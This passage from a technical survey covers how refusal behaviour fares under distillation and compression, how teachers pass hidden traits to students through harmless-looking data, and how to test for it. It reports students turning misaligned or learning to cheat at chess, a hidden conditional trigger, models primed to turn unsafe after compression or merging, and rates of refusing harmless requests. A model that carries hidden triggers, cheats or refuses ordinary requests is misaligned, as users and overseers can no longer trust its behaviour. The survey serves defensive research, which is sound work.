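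The attack success rates below are averages over seven benchmarks. The harmless prompts are 805 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, student | Harmless refused, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
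| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

The students became safer without adopting the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this, because the teacher scored only answers to harmful requests. Limiting the loss to 50 tokens may also have helped. Without that limit, mathematics and programming scores fell, but the researchers don't report how often that version refused harmless requests.

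The gains were clear for Qwen and small for Llama. The harmless test is also lenient because it consists of everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test. Even on the everyday requests, refusals nearly doubled for both Qwen models, though from a low base. The method also needs a model that can already refuse, so it can't add safety to one that has only been pretrained.

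In one failed version, the original model wrote the text in step 2 instead of the teacher. Most of the selected tokens were then line breaks, and training on them raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

### Distilled reasoning models and their starting points

The best-known distilled students are the smaller models that DeepSeek released in 2025 alongside R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained these students on about 800,000 examples written by R1, without reinforcement learning. R1 had a safety stage that used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, but no such stage is documented for the students.

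*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On a set of adversarial harmful prompts, the safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled reasoning models. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless ethics questions, against 0.5% for the chat models. They did better on privacy, where the share of answers that leaked personal details fell from 22.4% to 5.1% when the prompt included examples of protecting such details.

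These figures may not measure the effect of distillation. The smallest student came from the mathematics branch of the Qwen 2.5 family, but it was compared with the general chat version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. If a base model refuses 30% of harmful requests, its safety-trained chat version refuses 95%, and a student distilled from the base model refuses 50%, then distillation raised the refusal rate by 20 points, but a comparison with the chat version would make it look like a 45-point drop. Separating the effect of distillation from that of safety training the student never had requires comparing the student with its own starting weights.

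In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to compare six R1 students with their supposed starting models. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, four students scored lower than those models, by up to 9.8 points, and two scored higher. On risky questions that required written answers, four of the six students gave fewer harmful answers than their supposed starting models.

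However, the researchers assumed that every student began as an instruction-tuned model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have no instruction tuning, as the starting points of two students. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) lists base models for two more.

The 70-billion-weight student is a better case because both teams agree it began as a Llama chat model. In the Chinese test, its refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1% after distillation, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. But in English, Li and colleagues found that when harmful requests came with extra text encouraging the model to comply, the attack success rate rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after it.

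The languages, prompts and scoring all differed. The English study counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, but the original chat model had no separate reasoning to judge. The teams also disagree about whether the student began as Llama 3.1 or Llama 3.3. An increase of 50 points is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

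The English study concludes that distilling reasoning generally weakens safety. One exception is a student built on Qwen3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 9.0% on SORRY-Bench with similar prompts, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3 8B itself. Both models reason before answering, so the same scoring applies to both.

Comparing a student with the exact model it started from measures the effect of the whole distillation run, including its prompts and format. To find out what the teacher contributed, a developer needs to train a second student on the same prompts with answers from another source. A company choosing between two finished models can compare them directly, whatever they started from.

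### Checks before training

The first check is to count refusals in the teacher's answers before and after each filter. Suppose a teacher answers 50,000 prompts and refuses 1,500 of them, and a filter then deletes every answer shorter than 100 tokens. If only 90 refusals remain, the filter has removed 94% of them, although the dataset may look cleaner. Someone should read a sample of the deleted refusals, because some will be mistakes that deserve deletion. Someone should also count the answers that comply with harmful prompts and still passed the filters.

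The sample of answers chosen for reading should cover every combination of language and topic. The multilingual dataset had ten languages and 14 safety topics, or 140 combinations. A random sample of 500 answers would include only three or four from each on average, and including 20 from each would require 2,800 answers. A model can do most of the sorting if fluent speakers check part of its work. The developer should also list the languages that users will speak but the dataset lacks, because the pilot has to cover them too.

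In the pilot, the developer trains the real student on a few thousand examples, using the planned template and loss. A short run can be informative because Budathoki and colleagues saw compliance with harmful requests rise early in training with the chat template. The developer then tests the student and its starting model on the same set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming, and counts nonsense answers separately.

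Running the pilot with at least two random seeds helps avoid overreading small differences. In the multilingual study, Gemma's unsafe rate ranged from 18.8% to 21.6% across five runs of the same recipe. If the pilot shows a clear loss of refusals, easy variations to try next are plain refusals in place of boundary answers, a different template, and a student that already has safety training.

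## Traits that pass through harmless-looking distillation data

Counting refusals and reading samples of a teacher's answers can only reveal problems that show in the text. A student can also pick up a trait of its teacher from answers unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

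### A preference hidden in numbers

The main experiment works as follows:

1. Give a chat model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt such as "You love owls". This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the prompt about owls. This copy is the student.
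5. Fine-tune a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait.
6. Ask both students questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, according to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Preferences also passed to students through computer code and worked mathematics.

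The dataset can be small. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reused the original code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. Each answer had at most ten numbers, so a student saw at most 100,000 numbers.

Cloud and colleagues got the same result with a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. The student became misaligned even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

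*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of transfer in two open models. After training on numbers generated by a malicious teacher model, Qwen 2.5 7B gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0%. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.6%.

Traits usually don't pass between unrelated models. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen 2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

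### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly, by Δ_T. The student takes one small training step, Δ_S, towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write this step as proportional to JᵀJΔ_T, where J records how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. It follows that

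Δ_S · Δ_T ∝ ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are.

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and training the teacher to love owls changes its weights by +0.02 and −0.01. On some unrelated input, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. Training the student to match the teacher on this input changes its weights in proportion to 0.05 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05). The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the step as a whole still points partly along the teacher's change, since the dot product of the two is positive (0.15 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0025, which is 0.05²).

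If the output had instead risen by 1 and 2 units, the teacher's two changes would have cancelled out and the student would have learned nothing. The theorem allows this, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

The theorem's assumptions are also strict. The teacher and student must start with identical weights, the teacher's change must be small enough for a linear approximation, and the student must take only one small step of gradient descent. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover a teacher whose preference for owls comes only from a system prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

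Real training takes thousands of steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simple result stops holding as the weights move and other training examples interfere, although part of the pull towards the teacher remains. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks grew as the teacher moved further from the starting point, then weakened once it had moved too far.

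Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained a teacher to recognize digits, then trained a student to match the teacher's three spare outputs using only images of random noise. The student still recognized digits with 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

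The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student matched the spare outputs just as well. This shows that a very weak but steady pull can produce a large effect. Using this removal as a defence requires knowing the trait in advance. A general penalty for moving away from the original model early in training reduced accuracy only to 49%.

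### Which models and traits it affects

The September 2026 reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues supports the original claim, but the effect varied between models. It recurred in Qwen 2.5 7B, was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and was almost absent in Ministral 8B.

Results also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Transfer was generally weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

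Training on the numbers apparently weakened a form of refusal as well as implanting a preference. Qwen normally declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, but it declined fewer after training on numbers from teachers that had a favourite.

The effect grew stronger when the researchers limited the teachers to two-digit or one-digit numbers, although they had expected this to leave less room for a hidden preference. They tentatively suggest that a smaller set of answers concentrates the teacher's bias in fewer tokens. A dataset of short labels or scores is therefore not necessarily safer than one of long answers.

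Ministral's result doesn't show that it is immune, because the effect depends heavily on training settings. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, either by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Most of these experiments involve simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits in newer Qwen models:

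| Trait of the teacher | What the student trained on | Result in the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | French for 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0% with male names |
| Cheats at a computer chess game | Number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

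The French result is troubling because the student learned both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, and ordinary tests may never include that condition. The chess result is closer to a real safety problem, although the researchers had deliberately steered the teacher to cheat in every game.

In the French and chess experiments, the student was trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens. Matching probabilities instead of written answers strengthened transfer in several of the experiments, a drawback of an otherwise useful training target.

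### Competing explanations and what they imply for prevention

Token entanglement, an early explanation, does not seem to fully explain how preferences pass through distillation data. The hypothesis is that making one number more likely also makes an unrelated word such as "owl" more likely, so deleting the entangled numbers should stop the transfer. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which preferences still passed through data without those numbers.

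That later work traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of training removes the effect. But to find them, a developer has to know which biases to compare.

Paraphrasing the answers isn't a dependable defence. Shuffling or paraphrasing the data has destroyed the effect in some experiments, but Liu and colleagues cite other work in which the effect survived rewriting. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a bias and its traces depends on arbitrary structure in the model's weights, which would explain the experiments where the effect disappeared.

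Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's internal activity. A prompt such as "You love owls" has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data prevented nearly all of the trait's transfer to the student.

This theory predicts that a trait will transfer only if adding its vector to the original model produces the trait. The researchers tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen, and none transferred for the four animals whose vector had no effect. The theory also suggests why unrelated models rarely pass traits to each other, since they represent the same concept with different vectors. It may not explain every case, because in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the best single vector raised letter-counting accuracy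 to 48.8%, while the student reached 59.8%.

Nief and colleagues argued that the effect comes from training with LoRA add-ons. In their tests it was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained every weight, which would make full training a simple defence. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every add-on size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the most.

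When trained on about 26,000 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset many times had much less effect than adding new examples. These figures are close to worst cases because the researchers reported each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

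Feng and colleagues also found that penalizing large weight changes, a common way to limit the side effects of fine-tuning, made transfer stronger. They suspect that adopting a simple preference is an easy way for a constrained student to fit the teacher's data.

A test could miss a trait that a student model picked up from its teacher if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

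Liu and colleagues explain the effect as a gradual drift along a trait direction. For each answer they compute a preference gap, which is the answer's log-probability under the biased prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. The gap is positive on average in the teacher's data. It correlates only weakly with one example's effect on the student in a single step (0.05 to 0.27), but groups of examples with larger gaps produced clearly more drift over 200 steps (correlations of 0.77 to 0.85).

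This predicts that deleting a few suspicious examples will achieve little, because the drift comes from many tiny contributions. A more promising defence is to limit the drift itself. Liu and colleagues measure how far the student has moved along the trait direction and add a penalty whenever it leaves a narrow range:

| Model | Trait | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the limit |
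|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Malicious answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prefers owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The limit barely affected Qwen's accuracy on the number task but lowered Llama's by about four points in the animal experiments. After ordinary training, individual runs also differed widely from the average, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for whales.

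These results are consistent with those of Feng and colleagues. A penalty on weight changes discourages movement in every direction and can leave the preference as the easiest thing to learn, whereas Liu and colleagues' method discourages only movement towards the trait. Their method needs a description of the trait, so it can protect only against concerns that someone has already thought of, such as malicious answers.

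### Looking for the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits by reading examples, asking language models to classify them, and showing a model many examples at once, but none of these methods worked reliably. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so guessing would score 0.50.

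But the information is in the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues reasoned that no system prompt should predict the teacher's answers better than the one that produced them. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and learn a set of artificial tokens that, in place of a system prompt, make the dataset as predictable as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the artificial tokens into ordinary sentences.
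3. Build the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The prompt SALVE recovered included the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For one cat dataset, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other methods for finding prompts never produced one that included the animal, and an eighth did so in seven runs. SALVE also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student, so it can reveal a trait that might appear under different training settings.

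SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from an added vector instead of a prompt. It may also work less well for traits that are hard to put into words. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that made a model count letters as well as their student did. A suspicious prompt recovered by SALVE is therefore good reason to investigate a dataset, but an innocent-looking prompt doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

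Another option is to inspect the trained student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's trait from its weights alone.

Testing only for the teacher's known trait can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of the paper's comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer worried about a teacher that flatters users, for example, should probably also test the student for related habits, such as agreeing with false claims.

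### Could calibration text carry a trait?

None of these studies tested calibration sets, so this paragraph reasons from how the methods work. Suppose someone quantizes a model with GPTQ and uses an owl-loving teacher's numbers as calibration text. The owl-loving teacher would supply only the inputs, and GPTQ would choose quantized weights that keep each layer's outputs on that text close to the original model's. In the theorem's terms, the original model is the teacher, so Δ_T is zero and the compressed model has no change to inherit.

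Those inputs could still slightly change XXᵀ, the table of input strengths that GPTQ uses, and so some rounding choices. But nothing in the calculation pushes those choices towards a preference for owls. The same applies to pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, although deleting weights could accidentally weaken an existing behaviour. A hidden preference therefore seems very unlikely to pass through calibration statistics. Someone could test this by compressing the same model twice, once with numbers from a biased teacher and once with numbers from a control teacher, and comparing the results.

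The reasoning does not hold for quantization tools that train on their calibration text, because a trait could pass through that training as it does in distillation. In data-aware merging, by contrast, if a specialist model has a hidden trait, the trait is already in its task vector, and any data that raises the specialist's coefficient brings more of the trait into the merge.

### Checking the teacher

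Reading a distillation dataset catches visible problems, but it can't show that the data is safe. The developer also needs to know which model wrote the answers, how that model behaves and how it is related to the student.

The relationship between teacher and student has the largest effect on accidental transfer. Liu and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers, in every combination. With a malicious Qwen teacher, 45.2% of a Qwen student's answers were malicious, compared with less than 0.5% for Llama and Gemma students. Students that share their teacher's pretrained weights therefore need the most care. These include a pruned or quantized copy of the teacher in recovery training, and a model trained on the outputs of another fine-tuned version of itself. A small student pretrained separately from its teacher is less likely to pick up the teacher's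 traits.

Product names are a poor guide to whether two models share a base, as the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows. Different later training may not break the link between models that do. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from an OLMo 3 chat model helped predict the biased answers of an OLMo 3 reasoning model, and vice versa. If a supplier won't say what a teacher model was built from, it is safer to assume that it shares a base with the student.

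Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer between such pairs. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that deliberately planted traits can still transfer after the data is filtered, even between model families.

The teacher's safety record should cover the exact version that wrote the data, tested with the system prompt it had at the time. A model that behaves well by default can behave quite differently under a prompt added to make its answers livelier. In recovery training, using a more capable fine-tuned copy of the original model as the teacher, instead of the original itself, could also pass on whatever else that copy had learned.

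If the teacher's history is uncertain, a control student trained on answers from the student's own starting model is a useful check. If the two students respond differently to harmful requests, the teacher's answers are the likely cause, even if nobody can find anything wrong with them.

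## Testing whether safety survived

Care with the data, the recipe and the teacher lowers the risk that a model loses its refusals, but only testing the finished model can show whether it has. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examined many compressed versions of three small chat models. None of its measurements, including the number of bits and the loss of predictive accuracy, predicted which versions would refuse more or less than the original.

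### The procedure

1. Test the exact file that users will run, in the same software and with the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings as the finished product.
2. Give identical prompts to the model it came from, under the same conditions.
3. Use harmful prompts, some of them with jailbreaks, and harmless prompts, some of which sound alarming.
4. Sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable text.
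5. If the two models behave differently, change one choice at a time to find the cause.

The exact file matters because files with about the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B, which complied with 45.0% of them at full precision. These are the changes in four 4-bit versions:

| 4-bit version | Uses calibration text | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
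| Plain rounding (the default of the mlx-lm tool) | No | −10.3 points |
| GPTQ | Yes | −5.2 points |
| AWQ | Yes | +1.0 points |
| Q4_K_M (a format of the llama.cpp software) | No | +2.5 points |

Only the first two changes are statistically clear. Another reason to test the final file is that an attacker can prepare models so that unsafe behaviour appears only after compression or merging. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows this for pruning, and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows it for merging.

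The right comparison depends on the step:

| Step | Compare the result with | Repeat to measure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or pruning | The full-precision model | The draw of calibration samples |
| Merging | Every source model | The search for coefficients, and DARE's random deletions |
| Recovery training | The original model, and the compressed model before training | The training run, with new seeds |
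| Distillation | The student's starting weights | The training run, with new seeds |

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) follows this pattern for training, with five seeds for each run. It also includes a control in which models were trained on answers they had written themselves. Safety fell much less than with new data, so the content of the data, rather than the training process, caused most of the damage. The same control would also be useful for recovery training.

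Borderline prompts should make up a large share of the test. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that changed under quantization, depending on the format. This supports the earlier argument that compression mainly changes close decisions. The test should include jailbreaks for the same reason, as the merged Gemma model showed.

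The fourth group, unusable text, helps identify broken models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that a version of Gemma 7B quantized with SmoothQuant gave no unsafe answers because 99.8% of its answers were invalid. A classifier that detects only harmful text would give this model a perfect safety score.

Behaviors other than refusal can also change. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), refusal, instruction following and willingness to deceive declined independently of one another under quantization. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes compressed models that passed the usual checks of perplexity and accuracy but invented steps when carrying out a written procedure as agents. A company that sells an agent should therefore test complete tasks as well as single answers.

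### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether developers can skip safety tests on a compressed model and check only that it still answers ordinary questions well. The paper covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats included AWQ, GPTQ and seven levels of GGUF, the file type that llama.cpp uses to run models on personal computers.

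Kadadekar called a file a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files met this definition:

| Model | Method | Change in quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
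| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

Two of the other four files, both made from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusing less often, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and an eight-point gain from compression is odd enough to cast doubt on the score. The measured refusal losses also depend on the detector. According to the study's main judge, a language model, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These are still very large, and a second judge put every hidden-danger file in the same category.

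Kadadekar did not vary the calibration text, so the study can't show whether the text caused the losses. The comparison with GGUF suggests it did, because Q4_K_M normally uses no calibration text and no file in that format changed judged refusal by more than 2.7 points. But AWQ and GPTQ also choose their rounded values differently from GGUF, and Kadadekar ran them in different software.

Inspecting the models' internals did not help identify the dangerous files. The cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after quantization stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ file, including those that had lost more than half their refusals.

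### Why another audit found little damage

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety for most models. The study tested nine chat models at full precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, at six sampling temperatures. Six language models judged about 322,000 answers. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was to SmolLM3 3B, which was already the least safe model. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

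Both audits used AWQ, so the choice of compression method can't explain their disagreement. They tested different sets of models with different judges, which probably explains some of it. Kaya's experiments suggest that the results also differ because each compressed file has its own pattern of rounding errors.

Plain rounding lowered Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points. Kaya then made six altered versions of the full-precision model, adding either the same rounding errors in shuffled order or random noise of the same size. Compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points in these versions, with an average of −1.1. Reversing the sign of every original error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, though this change was not significant by itself. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the particular errors in a file, so two honest audits of the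 same model can disagree if they test different files.

Another of Kaya's versions had the real errors at half their size. Its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. A perplexity check would probably not have detected the difference.

A drop in successful attacks isn't always an improvement, because the model may also be refusing more harmless requests. The Llama model with plainly rounded weights also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, though that comparison was exploratory.

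Prasad and Pal considered sampling temperature a bigger risk than quantization. For vulnerable models, higher temperatures made decisions much less stable even when the average attack success rate changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. If the finished product samples its answers, the test should collect several answers to each prompt, because a user making a harmful request needs only one answer that complies.

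### When compression changes how a model refuses

A refusal detector can show a drop in refusals even when the model's refusal rate hasn't changed. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts both before and after quantization. Before quantization, the detector recognizes 90% of the refusals, so the measured refusal rate is 0.90 × 80% = 72%. Quantization then makes the model phrase its refusals in less familiar ways, and the detector recognizes only 75% of them. The measured rate falls 12 points, to 0.75 × 80% = 60%.

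More generally, if π is the true refusal rate, r is the detector's recall (the share of refusals it recognizes) and f is the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals, the measured rate is

m = rπ + f(1 − π)

If r and f stay the same, a detector that does better than chance can make a real change look smaller, but it can't create a change or reverse its direction. It can do either if r or f changes along with the model.

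In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed the cache in which a model stores its work on a long prompt, without changing its weights. A keyword detector measured refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a trained classifier measured 99.0% before compression and 99.5% after. A human reader checked 56 answers on which the two disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were polite refusals that contained none of the standard refusal phrases.

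Kadadekar's results suggest that quantization can have the same effect, because the files that lost the most refusals also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. For one Mistral 7B file, phrase matching and the language-model judge differed by 65 points.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tried to measure how much of an apparent loss of safety is real. They tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful instructions, at full precision and in the 4-bit format NF4. Their first keyword detector missed refusals that used a curved apostrophe, and it checked only the first 200 characters of each answer.

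After they fixed both faults, the detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals, from 58.0% to 53.3%. They then corrected this figure with human labels:

1. Two people labelled 90 answers to harmful instructions, without knowing which version of a model had written them.
2. The researchers divided all the answers into four groups, according to whether the detector found a refusal and whether a safety classifier found harm.
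3. The human labels gave the share of real refusals and harmful answers in each group.
4. The researchers multiplied these shares by the size of each group, before and after quantization.

By this estimate, harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The rest of the 4.7 points came from answers that neither refused nor caused harm (1.0) and refusals that the detector had missed (1.1). Quantization made the models less safe on average, but only by about half as much as the keyword count suggests.

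The human labels support the direction of this change better than its size. The two labelers agreed only moderately before they settled their differences. The method also assumes that quantization doesn't change the share of answers in each group that people would label harmful. If that share were 2.6 points lower in every group after quantization, the estimated rise would disappear, and 90 labels are too few to rule that out. Using a stronger classifier to form the groups gave a similar rise of 3.0 points.

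The changes also varied widely between models, so an engineer who releases one model needs the figure for that model. Over-refusal, as judged by that classifier, hardly changed on average (18.6% before and 19.1% after), but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

An engineer can apply the same idea at a smaller scale by having two people read every pair of answers whose label changed between the original and compressed models, plus a random sample of the other pairs, without knowing which model wrote which answer. A test with 500 prompts might produce 50 changed pairs. Adding 50 unchanged pairs would bring the total to 200 answers, which would take at most a day to read. The unchanged pairs are necessary because a detector can make the same mistake on both answers or miss a real change.

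### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and the compressed model refuses 85. Behind this difference, 8 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 3 changed back. The exact McNemar test sets aside the 89 prompts on which the models agree. It calculates how often 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3:

p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.23

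A split like this would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time, so 100 prompts don't establish a 5-point fall. The same proportions in 200 prompts (16 against 6) would give a p-value of about 0.05, and in 300 prompts (24 against 9) about 0.01. The engineer needs about 340 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of this kind at the usual 5% threshold.

Giving both models the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate prompts, the same test would take about 680 per model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar advantage in real model comparisons, with a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times.

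A high p-value doesn't show that safety survived. In the example with 100 prompts, the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of less than half a point, so the result is compatible with serious damage. It is better to decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable, then require the whole interval to fall within that limit. Kaya used 5 points in either direction. If 11% of the labels change, with equal numbers changing in each direction, a 5-point limit requires at least 120 prompts and a 2-point limit about 740. Over-refusal is just as hard to measure, so the test needs a similar number of harmless prompts.

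Some labels will change even when quantization has no overall effect. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals and the overall rate did not change significantly, but the label changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. An 8-bit version of the same model is therefore a useful control. If its refusal rate changes as much as the 4-bit version's, rounding to 4 bits is probably not the main cause of the change.

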